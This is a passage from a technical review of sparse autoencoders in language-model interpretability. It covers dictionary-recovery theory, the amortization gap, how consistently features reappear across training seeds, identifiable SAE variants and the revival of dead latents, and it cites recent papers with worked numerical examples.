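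The first-letter experiments suggest a much lower L0. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, single latents identified first letters best at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50–100 in the second half. These experiments used different SAEs and tasks, and Chanin and colleagues caution against treating the numbers as optimal because the results varied by letter. There may be no single correct L0, since at 750 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that the limit was too high for some latents and too low for others.

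### Concepts with the wrong shape

Even with a well-chosen L0, an encoder can isolate only certain kinds of concepts. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) study the region of activation space in which each latent fires. The encoder's design determines the possible shapes of these regions. For a latent to respond to one concept alone, that concept's activations must fit one of these shapes, so every design carries assumptions about how the language model arranges its concepts.

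Some of these differences follow from the formulas for the sparsity rules. ReLU and JumpReLU latents each fire on one side of a flat boundary. Neither can single out a concept that occupies a middle range, such as strengths between 1 and 2 along some direction, because anything stronger also turns the latent on. The region where a TopK latent fires also depends on the other latents.

Suppose one concept has the activation f, a unit vector, and another has 3f. A ReLU latent with encoder row f and a bias of −2 fires only on the second. In a TopK SAE without biases, tripling an activation triples every pre-activation and leaves their order unchanged, so both concepts turn on the same latents. This is true for any choice of weights, so more training would not give the two concepts different latents.

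The decoder of an ordinary SAE also assumes that concepts are directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts methods that make this assumption with methods that treat concepts as points. With two columns D₁ and D₂, an SAE can output any non-negative combination, such as 5D₁ + 3D₂. A point-based method can output only weighted averages, which lie on the line segment between D₁ and D₂. For a curved set of activations such as a circle, a point-based method places landmarks around the curve instead of using columns that span its plane. If the weekdays are separate states, as the experiment on Llama suggested, landmarks would describe them more directly.

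## Conditions under which the true dictionary can be recovered

For some kinds of data, an algorithm can provably find the true dictionary. The proofs assume that the features are few, rarely active or nearly perpendicular, and recent theorems about SAEs rely on similar assumptions. Language-model activations seem to violate most of them.

### Hardness in the worst case

Dictionary learning is intractable without assumptions about the data. *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) proved that finding the dictionary that represents a dataset most sparsely is NP-hard. Approximating the best sparsity to within a large factor is also hard.

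Dictionary learning is hard even when the dictionary has only two columns and each data point uses one of them. The task is then to draw two lines through the origin and assign each point to a line, minimizing the total squared distance between the points and their lines. The best lines for a given assignment are easy to compute, but N points have 2ᴺ possible assignments. *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (2015) proves that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can get within ε of the lowest error in time polynomial in N, the dimension and 1/ε.

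The proof converts a hard graph-splitting problem into a dataset of this kind. It therefore rules out an efficient method that works on every dataset, but not one that works on data generated by sparse features.

### Square dictionaries

Let F be the matrix whose columns are the true features f₁ to fₙ, and let a be the vector of their values, so that the activation is x = Fa. The easiest case is when F is square and invertible, with as many features as dimensions. Each value is then a linear function of the activation, aᵢ = w·x, where w is row i of F⁻¹.

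A weight vector that isolates one feature gives zero whenever that feature is off, so it gives zero more often than a vector that mixes that feature with others, which generally requires all of them to be off. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) uses this difference in sparsity to find the features. It proves that if the values are random and sparse, on the order of n log n data points of dimension n determine the features uniquely, apart from order and scale. When the values are sparse enough, the paper's polynomial-time algorithm probably recovers both the values and the dictionary. For GPT-2 small, whose width is n = 768, n log n is only about 5,100.

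In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass asked when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the ℓ1 norm of the codes, given exact reconstruction. For a square dictionary, the answer depends on its mutual coherence, the largest overlap between two different unit-length columns:

μ = max |fᵢ·fⱼ| over all i ≠ j.

Perpendicular features have a coherence of 0, and the three features 120° apart have a coherence of ½. If the coherence is low enough and the values are random and sparse, the true dictionary is very likely a local minimum, again with about n log n data points. Other local minima may exist, so this result applies only to a search that starts close to the true dictionary.

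Sun, Qu and Wright removed that limitation for perpendicular features in *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I* (2015). They used a smooth measure of sparsity to search for a unit vector w that makes w·x as sparse as possible. With enough data, and with each feature active less than half the time, this problem has exactly 2n local minima, close to the n features and their negatives, so every local minimum gives a correct feature.

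Two perpendicular features show why. Let each be active with probability p, with a normally distributed value, and let w make an angle θ with f₁. The average of |w·x| is then proportional to

p(1 − p)(|cos θ| + |sin θ|) + p².

The first term comes from inputs with one active feature, and the second comes from inputs with both features active. Between neighboring axes, |cos θ| + |sin θ| rises to a single peak at 45° and then falls, so the only minima are the four axis directions, ±f₁ and ±f₂. At p = 0.1, the average is 37% higher at 45° than on an axis.

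*Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere* (2015) extends the result to any invertible dictionary, with requirements that depend on how unevenly F stretches different directions. These guarantees need far more data than the n log n above. For perpendicular features, the theorem requires at least on the order of n⁵·⁵ data points, which is about 7 × 10¹⁵ for n = 768, ignoring constants. This many points is sufficient, but the method may work with far fewer.

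### Overcomplete dictionaries

If there are more features than dimensions, a linear readout may not be able to isolate any of them. The three features 120° apart sum to zero, so any readout vector w that gives zero for two of them also gives zero for the third.

Low coherence can still make the sparsest code unique. Suppose two different codes, each with at most k active features, produce the same activation. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k columns that adds up to zero. Let c be the largest coefficient in that combination, ignoring signs. The other columns have to cancel it, but their overlap with its column is at most (2k − 1)μ|c| in total. This is impossible if (2k − 1)μ < 1, so any code with

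k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

active features is the only one that sparse for its activation.

This condition applies to finding the codes when the dictionary is already known. Learning the dictionary as well is harder, and guarantees often depend on where the search starts. In *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, Schnass (2013) studied when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the K-SVD loss. The analysis assumes that the dictionary's columns form a tight frame, which means that together they cover all directions evenly.

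*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) presents algorithms built for low-coherence dictionaries. In practice, however, simple methods that alternate between updating the codes and updating the dictionary tended to outperform algorithms with guarantees. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) explained part of this success by showing that if every column starts close enough to a true feature, alternating updates bring it closer. The paper also gave the first efficient algorithm for low-coherence dictionaries that works almost up to the theoretical limit on the number of active features. Earlier algorithms that came this close to the limit took exponential time.

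### SAEs with tied weights and very sparse features

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an SAE with tied weights, E = Dᵀ, and no biases or sparsity penalty. In its setup, features are active independently with probability p, and no two have a positive dot product.

They proved that as p approaches zero, the true dictionary minimizes the reconstruction error and its codes equal the true values. Almost every nonzero activation then contains a single feature, which is the case that Tang and colleagues' approximate loss describes. As in the earlier three-feature example, the code is exact when only one feature fⱼ is active, because the ReLU removes negative overlaps. But a latent whose feature had a dot product of +0.3 with fⱼ would fire at 30% of fⱼ's strength.

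When several features are active together, the codes can be wrong even if the dictionary is right. The table gives two of Cui and colleagues' examples, with the sparsest code that exactly reproduces each activation.

| True features | True values | Activation | SAE code | Sparsest exact code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
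| Three features 120° apart | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | (0.3, 0.17) | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0 |

In the first example, the strongest feature appears weaker than the weakest one. A better encoder would not help, because opposite features cancel before the activation reaches the SAE. In the second example, a search would at least find two of the three active features, so part of the error comes from the encoder.

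Cui and colleagues also state that the true dictionary is the only solution when p approaches zero and m = n, but this needs an extra condition. The features (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have no positive overlaps, yet rotating all four by 45° gives another tied SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly. The same construction works in d dimensions, so 2d latents can always reach zero error without matching any feature. Uniqueness in a wide SAE therefore has to come from the sparsity rule, which this analysis leaves out.

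Reconstruction error can be zero even when the code is wrong. With the correct dictionary F, the reconstruction error is ‖F(a − z)‖², whereas the squared error in the code is ‖a − z‖². In the first example, a − z is (0, 0.8, 0.8). The contributions of the two nonzero entries cancel in the activation, so the reconstruction error is zero although the squared error in the code is 1.28.

To narrow this gap, Cui and colleagues weight the coordinates of the reconstruction error, giving less weight to those that mix many features. They take higher variance as a rough sign that a coordinate mixes fewer features. No choice of weights would fix the first example, because every coordinate of its error is already zero. In synthetic data with less sparse features, however, reweighting brought the codes closer to the true values. On Pythia-160M, it raised automated explanation scores at all 12 layers,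 by 3.8 percentage points on average. This is weak evidence that the SAE recovered more true features, because SAEs trained on random transformers can also score well on such tests.

### Group Bias Adaptation

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) proposed Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), a training method with a recovery guarantee that holds even when several features are active together. The method builds on their observation that a latent learns a feature most reliably when it fires about as often as the feature occurs. Nobody knows these frequencies in advance, so GBA covers a range of them.

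1. Divide the latents into groups, ten by default, and give each group a target frequency. The targets are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, for example from 50% down to 0.1%.
2. Train the weights on reconstruction error alone, leaving the encoder biases fixed.
3. Record how often each latent fires and its highest pre-activation.
4. If a latent fires more often than its target, lower its bias by a small fraction of its highest pre-activation. If it almost never fires, raise its bias by a small fraction of the group's average highest pre-activation.
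5. Clear the records and return to step 2. Chen and colleagues adjusted the biases once every 50 training steps.

Suppose a latent has a target of 5% but fires on 8% of activations, and its highest pre-activation is 0.6. With the fraction set to 0.01, the method lowers the latent's bias by 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. A latent with the same target that fires on only 2% of activations keeps its bias, because the method only adjusts latents that fire more often than their target.

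Chen and colleagues tested GBA on 128 features in 42 dimensions, using 8,192 latents. Half of the activations contained three features and half contained 20, so each feature appeared in about 9% of them. The table shows the share of features that had a high enough cosine similarity with at least one latent.

| Method | Cosine at least 0.9 | Cosine at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GBA, targets from 0.1% to 50% | 100% | 100% |
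| GBA, targets from 0.1% to 1% | 3.9% | 38.3% |
| TopK, k = 20 | 98.4% | 100% |
| TopK, k = 30 | 24.2% | 98.4% |
| TopK, k = 50 | 23.4% | 94.5% |

GBA failed in the second row because all its targets were far below the true frequency. With k = 50, TopK still found a latent within 37° of most features, but rarely within 26°. All three values of k were well above the average of 11.5 active features, so the experiment did not test TopK with an accurate or low setting. The measure also leaves out the thousands of latents that match no feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat these results as evidence that recovery depends on such assumptions, not as a ranking of methods for language models.

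### What the guarantee for GBA requires

The theorem covers a simpler algorithm than GBA, with one group of latents that all have the same fixed bias and therefore about the same firing frequency, q. It assumes that each activation contains exactly s features, chosen at random and equally strong, and that the feature directions are random. It also replaces the ReLU with a smooth approximation.

For large s, and ignoring logarithmic factors, q has to lie in the range

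p ≲ q ≲ min(√p, dp).

A feature that occurs on 0.01% of tokens could thus be learned by latents that fire on anywhere from 0.01% to 1% of them, if d is at least 100. The SAE also needs roughly

m ≳ n(1/q)ˢ

latents. Under these conditions, every feature ends up closely aligned with at least one latent after a constant number of training steps, with high probability.

With 1,000 features, three active at a time and q = 0.01, the formula gives a required width of a billion latents. With 36 active at a time, it gives more than 10⁷⁰ latents per feature. The width is this large because the proof makes each latent's output so small that the latents learn independently, so a feature is learned only if some latent happens to start out pointing toward it. In ordinary training, once one latent has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the reconstruction error and the other latents learn something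 else. Chen and colleagues' experiments needed fewer than three latents per feature.

In an earlier version of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) also asked when the data determine the features at all. Their main conditions are a small, fixed number of active features per activation, low coherence and rare co-occurrence. Rare co-occurrence means that among the activations containing one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be well below 1/√n. Any other dictionary that satisfies the same conditions must match the true one, except that it may split a feature into several.

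In training, recovery fell sharply as the co-occurrence rate approached the limit of 1/√n, which is about 6% for 256 features.

### The amortization gap

Recovering the dictionary is not enough to recover the codes. The optimization gap between an encoder's code and the best one a search could find is also called the amortization gap. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that a single-layer encoder cannot close this gap for every sparse code when n is greater than d.

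The proof considers activations with one or two active features. Let eᵢ be the encoder row for feature i, with no bias.

1. For fᵢ alone to give latent i a value of 1, eᵢ·fᵢ must equal 1.
2. For fⱼ alone to leave latent i off, eᵢ·fⱼ must be zero or negative.
3. For fᵢ + fⱼ to give latent i a value of 1, eᵢ·fᵢ + eᵢ·fⱼ must equal 1, so eᵢ·fⱼ must be exactly zero.
4. Applying this to every pair makes EF the n × n identity matrix, which has rank n. But the rank of EF can't exceed d, because activations have only d dimensions.

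The theorem assumes the restricted isometry property, which means that F roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) relaxes this property into a form that researchers can measure. The property ensures that a search could find the right code, so the failure comes from the encoder. In the earlier three-feature example, a tied encoder gives f₁ + f₂ the code (½, ½, 0), while the sparsest exact code is (1, 1, 0).

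The proof shows that errors are unavoidable, but not how large they are. As a rough estimate, with 16,896 random directions in 768 dimensions and 36 features active at strength 1, interference from the other active features typically changes a latent's dot product by about 0.2. With a threshold of 0.75, a tied encoder would then miss about four active features and switch on four or five inactive ones. A trained encoder might do somewhat better.

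O'Neill and colleagues measured the effect on 16 synthetic features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. Even when the true dictionary was given, replacing the encoder with a small multilayer network raised the correlation between codes and true values by nearly 10%. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, both the multilayer encoder and sparse coding found dictionaries about 10% closer to the true one. The gap can therefore make the learned dictionary less accurate too, because training fits D to the codes the encoder produces. Sparse coding may have had an unfair advantage, since the true values were negative half the time and ReLU codes cannot be negative.

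On GPT-2 small, an SAE with a multilayer encoder had slightly lower reconstruction error than an ordinary SAE and used 31 active latents instead of 36. Its median explanation score was 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE. However, 22% of its latents were dead, twice as many as in the ordinary SAE. A more powerful encoder does not guarantee a better code. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap closes only if the encoder is also trained well enough.

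This is consistent with the recovery theorems. O'Neill and colleagues require exact values for every possible sparse code, while many recovery results allow small errors or occasional failures on random data. Chen and colleagues' guarantee covers the directions of the latents, not their values.

### How the assumptions compare with language-model activations

The GPT-2 SAE just described is a useful test case because its size and sparsity are known. It has 22 latents per dimension.

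| Assumption | Where it appears | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| No more features than dimensions | Spielman and colleagues; Sun, Qu and Wright | 16,896 latents for 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small |
| No positive overlaps, which allows at most 2d features | Cui and colleagues | The same SAE has 11 times as many latents as this limit |
| Almost never more than one active feature | Cui and colleagues | L0 of 36 in GPT-2 small, 64 in GPT-4o and under 300 in Claude 3 Sonnet |
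| A small, fixed number of active features | Chen and colleagues | The number of active latents varies from one to over 80 per token with BatchTopK |
| Rare co-occurrence | Chen and colleagues | Every occurrence of "short" starts with S |

The right-hand column mostly describes trained dictionaries. A dictionary can have more latents than there are true features, and L0 depends on the researcher's settings, so these figures don't prove that the model itself violates an assumption. The first-letter example is stronger evidence because the relationship between the features is a fact about the text.

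Coherence is also a problem at this size. Any set of 16,896 directions in 768 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.035, so the uniqueness condition above covers at most 14 active features. Random directions would have a coherence of about 0.2, which lowers the limit to two. However, this condition covers even the worst combination of features. For typical combinations, the k log(n/k) rule gives about 220 dimensions for 36 active features, ignoring constants, which is well under 768. Sparse codes may therefore be recoverable in GPT-2 even though the worst-case guarantee fails.

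The co-occurrence limit is harder to meet when features are correlated. With 16,896 features, the limit is about 0.8%. If 36 independent features were active at a time, a given feature would be active about 0.2% of the times that another was. A pair that occurs together four times as often as chance would exceed the limit. In a strict hierarchy, the parent feature is active every time the child is, which is a rate of 100%.

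GBA nevertheless did well on a test involving such a hierarchy. On Gemma 2 2B, with 309 active latents on average, its absorption score for first letters was 0.004, compared with 0.016 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.027 for TopK at slightly higher L0. The recovery theorem excludes hierarchies, so it cannot explain this result. GBA also did not recover the letters cleanly, since its best latents identified them with F1 scores of only 0.6 to 0.7.

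## How much the learned features change between training runs

No recovery theorem clearly applies to language-model activations, so researchers instead retrain the same SAE with different random seeds, which set its starting weights, and check which features reappear. The share that reappears depends on the SAE's design and size, and on how researchers decide that two features are the same.

### Matching latents between two SAEs

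Latents have no natural order, so latent 7 in one SAE may correspond to latent 4,012 in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired latents across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder columns and once on the encoder rows. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

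"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" (2025) compares two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained from different random seeds on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, but they shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

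Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 on a test of how well the description predicted the latent's activity. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss features that another run finds.

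How much the features appear to change between runs depends heavily on the measure used. Suppose one SAE has columns at 0° and 30° in a plane, and another has columns at 20° and 90°.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of latents whose nearest neighbor has a cosine of at least 0.7 | 100% |
| Share with a cosine of at least 0.7 after one-to-one matching | 50% |
| Average cosine after one-to-one matching | 0.72 |

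Both columns of the first SAE are close to the 20° column, but a one-to-one matching can pair only one of them with it. For this reason, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports several such measures.

### Why another study found high consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, measured consistency between training runs as the average cosine similarity of matched decoder columns. TopK SAEs scored 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B, and the researchers concluded that high consistency is attainable.

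The measure explains part of the difference, because a score of 0.82 does not mean that 82% of latents are shared. But on Pythia-160M, about 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, which suggests that the dictionaries were also more alike than Paulo and Belrose's. Song and colleagues used half as many latents, and both a smaller dictionary and a smaller k increased overlap in Paulo and Belrose's tests. They also tried values of k from 20 to 640 and reported the one with the highest consistency, which was 20 for Pythia. They trained on the residual stream instead of an MLP's output, and on only 500 million tokens, which should have reduced agreement.

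The two studies also differ on ReLU SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found them more consistent than TopK SAEs, whereas Song and colleagues measured average consistency scores of only 0.47 and 0.57. Many latents in their ReLU SAEs rarely fired, which lowered the averages.

### Which latents come back

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table includes other designs, all with 16,384 latents.

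| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with ℓ1 | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |

These results support Paulo and Belrose's finding that ReLU SAEs are more stable, although the extra stability came with worse reconstruction. Consistency also fell as k rose. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) reported an extreme case on Pythia-70M in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. With three seeds, 64% of latents had a match in both other runs at k = 64, but only 3% at k = 256, where most latents had almost stopped firing.

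Rare latents are the least consistent between training runs. In Song and colleagues' Pythia SAEs, the average cosine similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most frequent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents affected reconstruction and the language model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many. When they repeated the experiment on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automated explanations still scored well. Comparing seeds can therefore reveal a failure that doesn't show up in explanation scores.

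The columns of unstable latents concentrate in a subspace with roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, and the main directions of this subspace in one SAE also describe the unstable columns of an SAE from another run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs end up with different columns within the same region. They reproduced this in synthetic data with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a single plane. The SAEs reliably found the 80, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but doesn't establish that it accounts for all of them in GPT-2.

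Lim and colleagues found that columns in crowded parts of the dictionary were more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because they thought crowding would leave columns room to rotate. The best single predictor of a column's stability was its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbors. Matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so the matches were not just columns that happened to lie close together.

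A cosine of 0.7 is still a loose standard, because it allows an angle of 45°. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing a latent has the same effect as removing its match in another SAE. If the columns have cosine c, the latents' values across inputs have cosine ρ, and the second latent's values are r times as large overall, the squared difference between the two edits, relative to the first, is

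1 + r² − 2rcρ.

With c = 0.7, this cannot fall below 0.51 even if the latents fire in perfect proportion. Li required a relative difference of at most 0.25 in the network's final output, and 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the setting. The experiments used image models, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

### Whether more data helps

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference early, but the features did not. By Paulo and Belrose's strict definition, these shares of latents matched the reference on Gemma 2 2B:

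| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

For BatchTopK at 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder still gave the same partner for 67% of latents. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs find recognizable counterparts before they learn accurate directions. Shared starting weights may be a simpler explanation. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different seeds. The study therefore measures the effect of data, not of the seed. Comparisons between Gemma Scope SAEs have the same limitation because those SAEs all started from one seed, according to what Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose.

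More data improves agreement between seeds, up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features leveled off at about 8%. A theorem from Ghosh and colleagues helps explain why more data may not be enough. It guarantees that two runs end with the same features if the sample is large, training approaches the lowest loss, and every solution with the lowest loss has the same features. More data makes the sample larger but doesn't ensure the other two conditions.

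### The same dictionary with different codes

Even if every training run produced the same dictionary, the codes might still differ between runs. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that for some dictionaries, two encoders can produce different codes with the same reconstruction error and the same limit on active latents.

Their construction works in two dimensions. Take k = 2 and the columns

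D₁ = (1, 0), D₂ = (0, 1), D₃ = (0.89, 0.45), D₄ = (0.45, 0.89).

The activation (1, 1) can be written as either D₁ + D₂ or 0.75D₃ + 0.75D₄. The corresponding codes, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.75, 0.75), share no active latents, and the TopK loss is zero for both. An ℓ1 penalty would be lower for the second code, because its values sum to 1.5 instead of 2.

The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. It uses a dictionary constructed to produce this result, and it allows encoders to output negative values. For example, writing (1, 0) with D₃ and D₄ requires a coefficient of −0.75 on D₄, which an ordinary SAE cannot produce.

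### The approximate restricted isometry property

Such cases cannot arise if D has the restricted isometry property, the earlier condition that decoding roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. In symbols, for some small δ,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. Subtracting the two codes above gives (1, 1, −0.75, −0.75), which is far from zero, but D maps it to zero. That breaks the lower bound for any δ below 1.

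Checking every combination of latents is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues check only combinations that occur in the data. They take two activations, let S be the set of latents active on either, and require the inequality for every z that uses only latents in S. To measure how far a dictionary is from this ideal, they use

R(S) = tr(G²)/|S| − 1,

where G contains the dot products between all the columns in S, and |S| is the number of columns. This equals the average, over the columns in S, of each one's summed squared overlaps with the others. It is zero for perpendicular columns and about 1.3 for the four columns above.

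Nelson and colleagues prove that if two SAEs satisfy this approximate property and have low error on almost every activation, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, apart from the order and sign of the latents. The agreement becomes exact as the error goes to zero. While formalizing the proof in Lean, a proof checker, they found that one assumption about the variety of latent values was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

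Another assumption is that, for every latent, there are pairs of inputs that have only that latent in common. This excludes feature hierarchies, because if a "labrador" latent always fires together with a "dog" latent, any two labrador inputs share both. An SAE with absorption could meet the assumption, since its dog latent stays off for labradors, so the theorem is consistent with every run learning the same absorbed dictionary.

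### Identifiable SAEs

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three ways to make it more identifiable. They let latent values be negative and kept the k largest in absolute value. They added R(S) to the loss as a penalty, estimated for each activation from the 2k largest pre-activations. In one version, they also replaced the one-pass encoder with five steps of

z ← AbsTopK(Az + E(x − b)),

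starting from z = 0, where AbsTopK is the signed selection rule. The learned matrix A can supply the suppression between overlapping latents that a one-pass encoder lacks.

The table shows results as the changes are added one at a time. After the latents of two SAEs are matched, code overlap is the number active in both codes divided by the number active in either. Both datasets have 768 dimensions, and every SAE has 4,096 latents.

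| Version | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: column cosine | Synthetic: code overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: column cosine | Pythia-160M: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Signed values | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With R(S) penalty | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

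The gains on synthetic data are large, but half of the true values there were negative, which the ordinary TopK SAE cannot represent. On Pythia, signed values alone gave the most stable codes. With k = 40, two TopK SAEs agreed on roughly 23 of the 40 active latents (an overlap of 0.40), and signed values raised this to about 31. The penalty made the SAE's own codes less stable, although it helped when a search algorithm found the codes.

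The five-step encoder had the lowest error on Pythia and the least stable codes. Nelson and colleagues take this to mean that the remaining obstacle is optimization, but we would see the same result if many different dictionaries reached nearly the same low error.

### What seed differences reveal about the loss

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences in learned features across seeds to a non-convex loss with many local optima. Their measurements are also compatible with a connected set of equally good solutions, or with a dictionary too small for all the features, so that each run learns a different subset. Some runs may also need more training.

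A shortage of latents can produce either separate minima or a valley of equally good solutions. Suppose that two perpendicular features of strength 1 each occur alone half the time, and the SAE has one latent. Without a penalty, the solutions form a valley, because the decoder column can point at f₁, at f₂ or anywhere between them and the average loss with the best encoder is 0.5. With an ℓ1 penalty of λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.595 at either feature but 0.631 halfway between, so the two features are separate minima. Runs with different seeds could then learn entirely different features even though both reached a global minimum, so a difference between seeds is not evidence of a spurious minimum.

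In Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, agreement between runs, measured by average cosine, was 0.60 with 80 latents for 800 features. With 160 latents for 80 features, it was only 0.77, although the average cosine with the true features was 0.95, because each run placed its spare latents differently. Low agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether a dictionary is too small or too large.

The measurement that could separate these explanations is the loss along a path between two trained SAEs. If W_A and W_B are their weights, the loss barrier, as defined in *BUMP* (2026), is

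max L((1 − t)W_A + tW_B) − ½(L(W_A) + L(W_B)), for t from 0 to 1.

A useful test would have four steps:

1. Train both SAEs until the loss stops falling, and compare their losses on the same new activations. If one is clearly higher, that SAE has not reached the lowest loss.
2. Reorder the latents of one SAE to match the other, then measure the barrier. In the earlier example of two swapped latents, it is 1 before reordering and 0 afterward.
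3. If a barrier remains, search for a curved path with low loss. In the one-latent example without a penalty, the straight line between the two solutions rises to 0.625, but rotating the column keeps the loss at 0.5 all the way.
4. Add the unmatched latents from one SAE to the other and retrain briefly. If they represent features that the second SAE lacked, they should reduce its error more than the same number of latents drawn from their shared subspace.

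Researchers have measured the loss barrier, the rise in loss along the straight line between two trained networks, in ordinary neural networks. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) found that reordering the neurons removed the barrier completely in sufficiently wide networks but not in narrow ones. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) describes earlier work that joined networks by curved low-loss paths after reordering, so a barrier on the straight line does not prove that two minima are separate. The seed studies of SAEs compare directions, codes and the effects of edits, and none appears to report the loss along such a path.

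An experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues comes closest to testing whether unstable dictionaries are worse solutions. They pooled the dictionary columns from several runs, built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. This dictionary was much more stable than an ordinary SAE's and explained almost as much variance. Further training made some of its columns less stable again, which suggests that directions found in only a few runs can still help lower the loss.

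## Training changes meant to avoid poor solutions

Of the changes proposed to avoid poor solutions in SAE training, auxiliary losses have the best record on language models, where they keep most latents alive even in very large dictionaries. Elastic-net penalties have also reduced dead latents on a language model, but with much worse reconstruction. The only evidence that any of the changes below recovers more true features comes from synthetic data, where the features are known.

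### Reviving dead latents

A dead latent gets no gradient from the ordinary loss, so its weights have to be changed another way. Resampling periodically replaces them with new weights that point toward inputs the SAE reconstructs badly.

A two-feature example from Tang and colleagues shows why this could help. Latent 1 fires for both f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1), and its decoder column is (½, ½). Latent 2 is dead. Each feature is reconstructed with a squared error of ½, and no small change to either matrix alone lowers the total. If resampling points latent 2 at f₁ strongly enough that it is selected there instead of latent 1, latent 1 can learn f₂ and the error can fall to zero. For real activations, Tang and colleagues report a single loss curve, from an SAE with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3.1 8B for 30,000 steps. The curve can show better reconstruction, but not whether the revived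 latents represent true features.

The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues works continuously. It asks dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones have missed:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²,

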